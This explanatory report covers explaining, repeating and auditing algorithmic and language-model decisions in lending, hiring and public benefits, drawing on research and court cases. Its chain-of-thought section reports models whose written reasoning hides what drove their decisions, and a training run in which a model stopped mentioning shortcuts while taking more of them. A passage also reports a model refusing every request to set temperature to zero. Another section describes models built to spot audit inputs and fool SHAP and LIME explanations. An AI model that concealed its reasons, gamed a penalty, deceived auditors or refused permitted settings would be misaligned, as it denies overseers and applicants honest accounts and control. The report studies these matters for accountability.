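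Explanations also remain useful for finding errors of fact. An applicant who learns that a debt ratio of 43 would have passed, and knows that the true figure is 40, has a strong case. The applicant's loan statements provide the proof, and the counterfactual shows which statements to look for. The Court of Justice suggested that a counterfactual might satisfy the right to an explanation, but Freiesleben and colleagues argue that it is not enough for the separate right to contest a decision. Developers can use the same methods before a system goes live, for instance to catch a model that rewards people for asking for 38 marks more.

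### When explanations disagree

All these uses require the explanation to describe the model accurately. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit model using a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications and compared how two methods, SHAP and LIME, explained it. The methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs but agreed only loosely on the order. This much agreement may be enough for a list of factors to check, but it is a poor basis for telling an applicant which factor mattered most.

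Pratama and Tseng also report that income was almost as likely to lower an applicant's score as to raise it. Some variation in direction is expected with Shapley values, because they compare each applicant with a reference. If the average income is 50, for example, an income of 40 lowers the score and an income of 60 raises it.

*XALIGN* (2026) describes a similar pattern in credit data. The methods agreed about the length and amount of the loan, but not about age. LIME and TreeSHAP found that age had opposite effects for the youngest applicants and several older groups, but KernelSHAP did not fully confirm this. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both calculate Shapley values, so even the choice of software within one method can matter. *XALIGN* treats agreement between methods as evidence and disagreement as a warning. This is sensible, although methods that test a model in similar ways may make the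 same mistakes.

The way a lender stores its data can change an explanation too. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of replacing exact ages with age bands. Only 0.8 to 5.8% of the predictions changed, but the SHAP values changed materially for a large majority of people. The ranking of the inputs hardly changed, which is reassuring for a lender that lists its reasons without numbers. With LIME, rerunning the software on the same data changed the ranking more than the age bands did.

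Explanations can also differ because the models do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models across 20 datasets. When two models made the same prediction for the same case, their three most important inputs differed in at least one place 76.8% of the time. Both explanations may be accurate, since the models reached the same result in different ways. In some cases from an income dataset, sex was among the top three inputs for one model but not for another. A lender's choice between two models with the same results may therefore determine which reasons it has to give.

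### When someone manipulates the explanation

A vendor that wants to hide what its model relies on may be able to manipulate the explanations. LIME and some versions of SHAP test a model on artificial applicants, whose data often form combinations that no real person has. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that detected the artificial applicants and scored them on a harmless input, while scoring real people on a protected characteristic such as race. The explanations then showed race as unimportant.

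Two later papers reproduced the attack and tested defences. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) used data on criminal defendants and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detected the hidden bias substantially better than the original methods. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes a method for scoring explanations that, in its tests, always rated the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. An attacker who knows about these defences could try to evade them.

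A vendor can also mislead an auditor without building a model that behaves differently when tested. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) considers an auditor who can calculate SHAP values but has no say in how the vendor prepares the data. The vendor can make a protected characteristic look less important than it is by regrouping racial categories or dividing a numerical feature into bands.

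Popoola and Sheppard conclude that explanation methods applied after the fact are structurally unable to certify that a process was fair. This is convincing for outsiders who can only query the model, but investigators who can also examine the training data and code have more evidence. A decision maker should still be careful about relying on a vendor's SHAP chart to defend a decision, unless someone independent chose the data format and ran the analysis.

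### When a language model gives the reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step, in ordinary sentences, before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, may not be the reasoning that produced the answer, even though it looks like the explanation an applicant needs.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they guided the decision. The paper collects many examples of unfaithful reasoning. In one, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that it combined ordinary calculation with a kind of memorised table for adding numbers of roughly that size. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. In another experiment,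 researchers added a suggested answer to the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and researchers disagree about what the hint experiments prove. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the objection that a model may leave out an influence because it can write only a limited amount, which would make its account incomplete but not unfaithful. This distinction won't help a lender much, because a notice that omits a principal reason for the refusal is defective either way.

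There is also evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) adds that reasoning models are more faithful than other language models, but far from perfect. A model may have to write out its reasoning to solve a difficult proof, but it probably doesn't have to for a loan application, because it can refuse someone with a debt ratio of 50 without working anything out.

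The most relevant experiment is *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), in which seven language models decided on job candidates, loans and university admissions. The researchers produced two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion or the formality of the writing. If the difference systematically changed decisions, they checked whether the models' reasoning had cited it.

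In the loan experiment, which used 2,500 synthetic applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In the cases where the decision changed, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model described the debt as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Five of the seven models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 points, usually without citing gender.

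These effects are small, so most applicants would have got the same decision either way. The models are from 2025, and the software that rewrote the applications may sometimes have changed more than the intended detail. But a lender reading the finished reasons cannot tell which refusals were affected, because the explanation about debt would have looked respectable in both versions.

A lender can test a model's stated reasons by changing the factor cited as decisive and checking whether the decision changes as the reasoning implies. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes this test. If the stated reason for refusing a loan is a debt ratio of 50, the lender can submit the same application with a ratio of 30. To find unmentioned factors, the lender also has to vary details that are not in the model's explanation, as Arcuschin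 and colleagues did.

Training a model to write more acceptable reasons can make those reasons a less reliable account of what it did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

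This was a small run unrelated to lending, and no production model came out of it. Still, a lender should be wary of training a model not to mention details such as an applicant's postcode, because the model might learn to stop mentioning the postcode but continue using it.

Some lenders may use a language model only to turn SHAP and LIME results into a readable letter. Pratama and Tseng tried this with phi-2, a small model from 2023. In one case they checked, the model was given the four main factors and the direction of each, but it reversed the direction of three. Current models are much more capable, and one case is little evidence of how often this happens. Lenders have little excuse for not checking the directions before sending the letter, since software can do it automatically.

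### Are human reasons any better?

*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a post by the law firm Debevoise, argues that critics hold AI to a standard that people don't meet. A loan officer may not know how much a gloomy view of the economy influenced a decision to refuse a loan. Members of a hiring committee may each remember a different reason for choosing the same candidate. The firm thinks it is possible to give the main reasons for most decisions made with generative AI, which is the kind of explanation US credit law requires.

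The post includes no experiments, but psychologists have long had evidence for its view of people. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons.

The comparison is fair, but it doesn't excuse a lender that gives false reasons. Regulation B requires accurate reasons whether a person or a model made the decision. A lender also has better ways to check a model than to check a loan officer. It can submit the same application to a model hundreds of times with one detail changed, whereas a loan officer would soon notice. And a hidden preference in a model affects every applicant, not just those assigned to one loan officer.

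### The case for simple models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that, when the stakes are high, organisations should use models that people can read directly instead of explaining opaque models after the fact. Examples include a points table, a small decision tree and the scoring formula above. The explanation is then the model's own calculation, so it cannot differ from what the model does.

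The usual objection to simple models is that they predict less well. Pratama and Tseng write that the best complex models beat logistic regression, a standard method that gives each input a fixed weight, by enough that lenders are unwilling to give them up. But their own results suggest that making an already complex model more complex improves it little. Their system combined five models. Out of 1,422 defaults, it caught only six more than a single well-tuned random forest, and it reduced the cost of errors by less than 2%. A random forest averages many decision trees and is also hard to read, so this comparison doesn't show that a points table would have done as well.

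The German loan data don't settle the question either. A decision tree with at most three levels of questions was right 73% of the time, against 68% for the large tree that produced the odd result about 38 marks. But the large tree was a deliberately weak baseline, and 70% of the borrowers in the dataset were good risks, so approving everyone would have been right 70% of the time.

A simple model can also be wrong or discriminatory. The formula in the scoring example is readable, but it still produced the wrong result for someone whose debt ratio was really 40. However, anyone who has the formula can put in the correct figure and get 360. With a complex model, the applicant depends on the lender to rerun the calculation. If a lender publishes its formula, competitors can copy it and some applicants will try to game it. A lender that prefers a complex model should at least be able to show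 how much accuracy it gains on its own applicants, and be willing to recalculate a score when someone proves that the data were wrong.

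## Must the same case always get the same answer?

A points formula always gives the same score for the same data, but a language model may approve a loan application in the morning and refuse an identical one in the afternoon. People use "consistency" to mean at least four properties, and a system can have one without the others.

| Property | What a lender would check |
|---|---|
| Identical output on a rerun | Does the same file get the same decision twice? |
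| Stability under irrelevant changes | Does the decision stay the same if someone rewords a sentence or changes the order of the files? |
| Like treatment of like cases | Do two applicants with the same relevant facts get the same decision? |
| Stability across versions | Does today's model decide as last month's did? |

A lender with a perfectly repeatable formula still treats like cases differently if one branch records student debt and another leaves it out.

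### What courts look for

The main legal rules concern equal treatment of similar cases and changes of practice, and none of them mentions running the same case twice. Under EU law, public authorities may not treat comparable situations differently without an objective justification. English law has no separate rule of this kind. The UK Supreme Court held in 2018 that unequal treatment by a public body is unlawful only if it is irrational or breaches some other rule. Under a 2009 US Supreme Court ruling, a federal agency that departs from its earlier policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it.

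Private companies have more freedom. Outside discrimination law, a lender generally has no duty to treat two similar customers alike. But if rerunning an application gives a different result, that result can be used as evidence against the lender. If the lender told an applicant that it refused them because of their debts, and the next run approves them with the same debts, the applicant can argue that the stated reason did not decide the case.

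### Idaho's care budgets

*K.W. v. Armstrong* shows that a repeatable system can still be legally arbitrary. The 2015 appeal dealt with notices that failed to explain cuts to care budgets. In 2016 the trial judge, B. Lynn Winmill, ruled on the formula behind the budgets in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*.

An assessor visited each person and recorded their needs on a form of about six pages. Software then turned each answer into a dollar amount. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments to reach a final budget. The same answers always produced the same figure until Idaho changed the formula. In July 2011, the state adjusted the weights, variables and starting amount, and many people's budgets then fell, according to midpage, a legal research site.

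Idaho built the formula on poor data. It started with 3,512 records, threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong, and could use only 733 in the end. One record listed a budget of $24 million. State staff estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15% of participants too little, but nobody had checked how many people this affected. Idaho also knew that it should recalibrate the tool every year but had not done so. When staff still reconsidered budgets, they raised 62% of the ones they reviewed. People with a real shortfall were probably more likely to ask for a review, so this figure doesn't mean that the tool was wrong 62% of the time.

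Idaho replied that the average participant spent less than their budget allowed. Judge Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics" and held that the tool's unreliability arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. He ordered the state to submit a plan for improving the tool and testing it regularly, but did not demand perfection.

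Human review failed too. On appeal, two managers could raise a budget only if a person's "health and safety" required it, and no regulation defined the phrase. One manager testified that she used her own judgment. Winmill ordered Idaho to write down a standard, because without one, two people with the same needs could get different answers depending on who read the file.

The ruling depends on a person's property interest in public benefits, so a rejected loan applicant couldn't rely on it. It also didn't fix the problem quickly. The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group behind the lawsuit, reports on its case page *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the parties settled in 2016 but Idaho has yet to introduce a fair new system. In 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the process.

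### Why a language model can change its answer

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the one with the highest score. At temperature zero it always picks the highest-scoring token, but the same question may still get different answers because the scores can change slightly between runs.

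Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. If a computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how it arises on a busy server, which processes several customers' requests together in a batch. When a request is alone, the chip may split a sum between two processors and calculate (a + b) + (c + d). In a larger batch, it may add the four numbers one after another. The results differ only in the last digits, but if two tokens have almost the same score, this can change which one the model picks. The model then generates the rest of its answer based on that token.

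In a September 2025 post, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified varying server load as the main reason nearly all online models give different answers to the same input (quoted in Willison, 2025). A loan applicant's result could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the time.

Vendors also update their models. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) cites earlier research in which ChatGPT's behaviour changed substantially under the same version name. A lender may also lose the settings it relied on. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, found that Claude Opus 5 rejects any request to set the temperature to zero.

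### What repeatability costs

Engineers can force the chip to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers from a small model this way, but the server handled about 61.5% less work, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). A later version by another team reduced the loss to about 34%. Requests from other users can also slow down. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a repeatable answer cut the output of its whole batch of 11 by 56%.

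Newer methods add less overhead. Zhao and colleagues fill up each batch to a fixed size with dummy requests, so the chip keeps the order of its calculations the same. Their system handled 15 to 324% more work than the earlier approach. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more delay on fixed hardware and software. Neither method guarantees the same answer after a change of chip or software version, and a lender will probably have changed one or the other by the time a case reaches court.

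Some products' deterministic modes also fail to give identical output every time. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested these modes in two widely used server programs. With one small model, three of the four configurations gave identical scores in every test, but with another, all four produced mismatches. Most such mismatches are too small to change a decision, but a lender that has promised identical output cannot assume that switching on the mode will guarantee it.

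A lender that runs its own model and makes a few hundred decisions a day can easily manage with a slower server, but one that rents a model over the internet depends on what the vendor offers.

### How often do decisions vary?

Suppose a system approves a borderline application in 90% of runs. The chance that one of two runs approves it and the other refuses it is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. Of 1,000 applicants in this position, about 100 would be refused by chance.

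In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested whether models give the same answer when asked the same legal question repeatedly. They took 500 questions from US appeals on which the judges had split and asked each model every question 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners on different runs for 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o for 43% and Gemini 1.5 for 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in how the model had weighed the arguments.

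Those models are now old, and the questions were unusually hard. More recent models seem steadier on a quick screening task. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 the same 191 borderline job applications three times. When each decision was made in one step, GPT-5.5's answer changed between runs for 2 applications and Opus 4.7's for 5. But this procedure rejected almost everyone. With a lower pass mark, which put more applications close to the line, the numbers rose to 15 and 14. In a longer procedure, where one copy of the model argued for the candidate and another for the employer, the result changed for 28 applications with GPT-5.5 and 21 with Opus 4.7.

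Clear cases change less often. Han ran 32 financial cases through Claude Opus 5, for 960 runs in total, and only one run differed from the usual answer. In that run, the model changed a clear credit approval to a referral and cited a single late payment, so a lender reading the file would have had no reason to suspect chance.

A larger model can be less repeatable than a smaller one. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) tested models on financial tasks at temperature zero. Two small models gave identical output every time, but the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did so only 12.5% of the time. The paper ran each test only 16 times, and two differently worded answers can contain the same decision.

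Irrelevant changes may be a bigger problem than reruns. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, asked four models to choose between a stronger and a weaker résumé. All four picked the stronger one more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, changed the wording and layout of résumés without changing the evidence of competence. They found that models good at identifying stronger candidates were not necessarily stable.

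Roy and colleagues also varied the surname on each résumé. They found no significant overall effect, but scores for some pairs of surnames differed sharply. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers looked for such pairs after the experiment, so chance may explain part of the gap. An employer that only reran the same files would miss the effects of order, layout and name, because these stay the same each time.

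### When the system changes between two applicants

Two people with the same finances may apply to a bank a week apart, with a model update in between. Han tested four releases of Claude Opus, published over 185 days, on the same 32 cases. The second release reproduced all of the first one's usual decisions, but the later ones reproduced only 90.6%. Every changed decision became more cautious, for example from "buy" to "hold". The third and fourth releases changed different cases, so a bank can't assume that a decision unchanged by one update will also be unchanged by the next.

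Conventional credit models have the same problem. In another of Han's experiments, a routine refresh changed an applicant's score by only 0.0092, but that moved it across the threshold. The bank would then be defending a refusal that its current model would not make.

Changing how the work is organised can also change decisions, even when the model stays the same. When Han replaced a single AI agent with a chain of ten built on the same small model, the two arrangements agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. Gao and Jiang found a similar effect in hiring, with the pass mark adjusted to let through about the same number of people. GPT-5.5 consistently passed 43 applications in one step and 36 in the longer procedure, but only 24 applications were in both groups.

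Updating a model is not unfair in itself. The new version may be more accurate, and an organisation can't be expected to keep a worse one for the sake of earlier applicants. A public body is in a weaker position if it didn't notice that the update changed its decisions, because it can hardly give good reasons for a practice it doesn't know it has. An organisation can guard against this by running a fixed set of old cases through each new version and having someone decide whether any differences are acceptable before it goes live.

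### When equally good models disagree

A lender that never updates its model still made some arbitrary choices when building it. For example, developers often start training from random numbers, and different numbers can produce a model that is just as accurate overall but rejects different applicants, an effect called predictive multiplicity.

Suppose a lender trains 100 equally good models, and 37 of them approve an applicant while 63 refuse. If approval is correct, 63 models are wrong. If refusal is correct, 37 are wrong. Nobody needs to know which is correct to conclude that at least 37 are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general rule:

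> chance that a randomly chosen model decides wrongly ≥ the smaller of the share that approves and the share that refuses

The estimated lower bound here is 37%. The theorem assumes that the applicant's data are accurate and that the lender in effect picked its model at random from the equally good ones. It also assumes that there is one correct decision, which depends on the true chance of repayment for people with these data and on how much risk the lender accepts. If the lender has a good reason to prefer its own model, such as better predictions for self-employed people like this applicant, the choice is no longer random and the bound doesn't apply.

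With few models, the estimate tends to be too low. If the true split is 50–50 and the lender trains only two models, they will agree half the time, and when they do, the estimate will be zero. Even if many models agree, they may all be wrong, since they may have learned the same mistake from the same data.

The split between the models shows that the lender's evidence doesn't settle the case, which is a useful argument against a lender that presents its refusal as the only possible result. But the 37% figure is not the chance that this refusal was wrong. If refusal is the correct decision, the 37 approving models are wrong and the applicant has nothing to complain about.

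How useful it is depends on why the models disagree. If the lender's threshold is an 80% chance of repaying, and some models estimate the applicant's chance at 79% and others at 81%, the applicant is borderline, as some applicants will be at any threshold. If some models estimate 40% and others 95%, the lender knows very little about this person, and a refusal is much harder to defend.

Freiesleben and colleagues want decision makers to tell people how much the models' answers differed. They acknowledge the cost of training many models that all meet the same standards of fairness and accountability. They also argue that the GDPR's right to an explanation may already cover this information. That seems optimistic, because the Court of Justice, in the case about CK's phone contract, required an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and the lender with 100 models applied only one of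 them.

### Averaging, abstaining and asking a person

One remedy is to run the system several times and take the majority answer. If it approves an application in 90% of runs, the majority of five runs will approve it 99.1% of the time, and two such votes will disagree 1.7% of the time, compared with 18% for two single runs. But if it approves in 50% of runs, the majority is still equally likely to go either way. Repetition doesn't remove a systematic preference either. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which studies language models as evaluators, warns that a preference for whatever comes first can skew the majority even over many runs. An employer can reduce the effect of order by showing the system each pair of résumés in both orders.

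A lender can also combine different models. A majority vote among the 100 models would refuse the applicant every time, 63 to 37. The lender would no longer have to pick one model arbitrarily, but the majority may be wrong, and the applicant would probably find a consistent refusal just as hard to accept.

When its answers conflict, the system can instead abstain and pass the case to a person. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) argues for abstention in high-stakes decisions because models struggle most with similar candidates. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better-qualified candidate in 96% of pairs whose relevant qualifications differed, but employers often choose between people who are almost equally qualified.

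Abstention only works if the system detects that a case is unstable. An application with a 90% chance of approval on each run has a 73% chance of getting the same answer three times in a row, so three runs would miss most such cases. Each extra run costs money, and a referral delays the decision. The person who receives the referral may also decide differently on another day or be less careful than a colleague. Referral helps little if reviewers have no standard to apply, as with Idaho's undefined "health and safety" test.

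The simplest fix is to decide each case only once and save the result. This stops a refused applicant from reapplying until the system approves them. With a 10% chance of approval each time, an applicant would have a 65% chance of being approved at least once in ten attempts. But the system's decisions can still vary between applicants, so the next person with the same finances could get a different answer.

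### The same mistake for everyone

A more basic objection is that a perfectly consistent system repeats its errors in every identical case. Qin and colleagues note that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still produce the wrong output. Idaho's tool gave the same inadequate budget to everyone with the same answers on the form.

A system can look more consistent as it gets worse. When Han lengthened a chain of small-model agents from 5 to 40, agreement between reruns rose from 75% to 87.5%, but the chain became less able to tell cases apart. With 5 agents it cleared some money-laundering alerts and escalated others, while with 40 it escalated all eight. Rerun tests don't measure the ability to tell cases apart, so a lender that refused every applicant would score 100%.

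This is a good reason not to treat repeatability as proof of quality, but it doesn't justify randomness. A repeated error leaves a pattern that an auditor can find, and the organisation can correct the error for everyone at once. If errors are random, each victim has an isolated case that the organisation can easily dismiss as bad luck. The advantage of repeatability disappears if nobody looks for the pattern, as in Idaho.

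### Are people more consistent?

Human decision makers vary too. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) worked out simple decision rules from one judge's past cases. The rules were wrong about that judge's decisions only around 6% of the time, but were wrong much more often for two other judges. A defendant's result may therefore depend on which judge gets the case.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that a model used as an evaluator agreed with its own earlier verdict 86% of the time, while human evaluators in two earlier studies agreed with each other 81% and 66% of the time. This comparison favors the models because it sets one model's agreement with itself against agreement between different people. Different models agreed with each other 76% of the time, which is within the human range.

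People can also dispute whether more consistency would be an improvement. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model nearly the same experimental cases that human judges had decided. The model followed precedent more accurately than the judges did, as had a group of students, who most people would agree were not qualified to be judges. The judges may have made mistakes, or they may have seen good reasons not to apply the rules strictly, which a more consistent system would have missed.

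Two judges may lawfully reach different results in good faith, but a judge may not decide by chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme cite James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a child custody question by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him from office. A language model, unlike a coin, gives reasons, which may be sound. But if it gives equally sound reasons for the opposite result on the next run, its reasons don't explain why the losing party lost.

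People may also give different answers to the same case, but a loan officer is much harder to test than a model. An organisation that replaces its staff with a model may therefore get less variation than before and still find its decisions harder to defend, because the other side can now prove that they vary.

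## How is discrimination by an AI system shown or rebutted?

A model that gives identical applications identical answers can still reject women far more often than men. US law offers two ways to challenge this. In a disparate treatment claim, the claimant argues that the decision maker treated them differently because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or race. In a disparate impact claim, the claimant argues that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

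### Treatment and impact

The tutoring company iTutorGroup faced a claim of disparate treatment. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant exposed the rule by resubmitting the same application with a later date of birth and getting an interview. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000.

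Few employers today would write an openly discriminatory rule, but a language model may favour one sex without anyone at the company wanting it to. US courts have not settled whether this counts as the employer's intent. Disparate impact claims avoid the problem because they don't require proof of intent.

The Supreme Court accepted such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded Black applicants disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, also covers the consequences of a practice. Congress wrote impact claims into the statute in 1991.

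The Justice Department opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) describes the three steps of a disparate-impact case. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice that causes less disparity.

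In 1989 the Supreme Court rejected a claim by workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery because they relied only on the racial make-up of its different jobs. They had to identify the "particular practice" that caused the imbalance. In a 1982 case, a Connecticut agency used a written test that excluded a disproportionate number of Black candidates, then promoted enough of the Black candidates who passed to balance the final numbers. The Court held that the balanced result was no defence to a claim about the test. An employer whose AI tool screens out too many women therefore can't defend the tool by having managers select more women at the interview.

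### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

The European counterparts are direct and indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Courts consider less harmful alternatives when deciding whether the means are necessary, not in a separate third step. They have no standard ratio for measuring the disadvantage.

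In December 2020 a court in Bologna applied this test to software that the delivery company Deliveroo used to rank its riders. Higher-ranked riders could book their shifts earlier. The software lowered the ranking of anyone who missed a booked shift without cancelling in time, whatever the reason, so it penalised riders who went on strike as well as those who simply didn't turn up. The court found indirect discrimination because the software treated every absence alike, and Deliveroo could not defend this as equal treatment.

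EU law on race and sex discrimination covers work and access to goods and services, including loans. For religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, the EU directives cover only work, although national law in the UK and many EU countries goes further.

### How large must the difference be?

In the United States, the best-known measure is the four-fifths rule from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

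Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 150 of 400 women pass an AI screening. The rates are 50% and 37.5%, so the ratio is 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75, which is below 0.8. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician divides it by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between groups this large:

> z = (0.5 − 0.375) / √[0.464 × 0.536 × (1/1,000 + 1/400)] ≈ 4.2

Here 0.464 is the overall pass rate, 650 out of 1,400. US courts often treat a value above two or three as significant. If men and women had the same chance of passing, a gap this large would occur less than once in 10,000 times.

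If 10 of 20 men and 3 of 8 women pass, the ratio is again 0.75, but z is only about 0.6, and chance would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time. If one more woman had passed, the ratio would have been exactly 1. The opposite problem arises with large numbers. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women pass, the ratio of 0.9 satisfies the rule, but z is about 7, so chance can hardly explain why 500 fewer women passed.

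The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. A lender that approves 98% of men and 92% of women has an approval ratio of 0.94, but it refuses women four times as often as men.

A significant difference can still have an innocent explanation. The 1,400 applicants in the example might have applied for two different jobs:

| Job | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|
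| Warehouse | 450 of 750 (60%) | 105 of 175 (60%) |
| Office | 50 of 250 (20%) | 45 of 225 (20%) |
| Both | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) |

Men and women passed at the same rate for each job. The overall gap arose because more of the women wanted the office job, which was harder to get. This would be a strong rebuttal if the employer can show that the applicants chose the jobs themselves and the software did not steer them.

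### Why a system cannot satisfy every measure

The four-fifths rule compares outcomes, regardless of whether the system's decisions were correct. Computer scientists have proposed many measures that compare errors instead, but a system usually cannot satisfy all of them at once.

Suppose a lender refuses everyone its model flags as likely to default. The model has the same precision in two groups of 1,000 applicants (80% of the people it flags would default) and the same detection rate (it flags 60% of those who would default). But the base rate of default is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

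| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default and refused | 300 | 120 |
| All refused | 375 | 150 |
| Would repay but refused | 75 of 500 (15%) | 30 of 800 (3.75%) |

The last line is the false positive rate. A person in group A who would repay is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B. This follows from a formula that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017:

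> false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate

This gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 15% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 3.75% for group B. If the base rates differ and the model makes any mistakes, the lender can equalise the false positive rates only by letting the precision or the detection rate differ. For example, if it raised group B's false positive rate to 15%, it would refuse 120 people in that group who would repay and 120 who would default, so precision for group B would fall to 50%.

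In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The vendor replied, also correctly, that a high score was about equally likely to be right for both groups.

A defendant therefore can't promise that its system is fair by every measure, and a claimant can usually find a measure it fails. In the lending example, the two groups' approval rates are 62.5% and 85%, a ratio of 0.74. The lender fails the four-fifths rule even though its precision and detection rate are equal for the two groups. It would have to rely on its business justification, the difference in defaults.

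An organization using an AI system should choose its main fairness measure before it sees the results and write down why. The choice should reflect the harm at stake. If a fraud flag stops someone's benefits, the false positive rate deserves the most weight, because innocent people lose their income. The organization should also report the other measures, since a claimant's expert will calculate them anyway. It also needs to check the base rates. If "good employee" means someone managers rated highly, and the managers underrated women, a model can have equal precision for men and women and still reproduce the managers' prejudice.

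Since 1991, Title VII has barred US employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, so they cannot legally fix a disparity in hiring by setting a different pass mark for each group.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

An employer can look for another model with a smaller disparity between groups. Models that predict equally well can disagree about individuals, so they can also select different shares of each group. Developers can train dozens of versions with different inputs or settings, discard those that predict too poorly, and compare each group's selection rates across the rest.

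Suppose an employer's current model predicts job performance correctly for 80.0% of 1,000 test cases and has a ratio of 0.75. Another version gets 79.8% right and has a ratio of 0.86. The difference in accuracy is two cases, or 0.2 percentage points, which is far less than the sampling error of about 1.3 percentage points in each figure. The employer would struggle to justify keeping the first model.

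A model is harder to compare with a less discriminatory alternative if the alternative is two points less accurate, or equally accurate but more expensive to run. An outside monitor reviewed the online lender Upstart's models until 2024, but the monitor and Upstart never agreed on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up. The best of fifty versions may also have a good ratio by chance, so the employer should test it on new data. Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas argued in 2025 that no formula can define a less discriminatory model, and that courts will need a standard of reasonableness.

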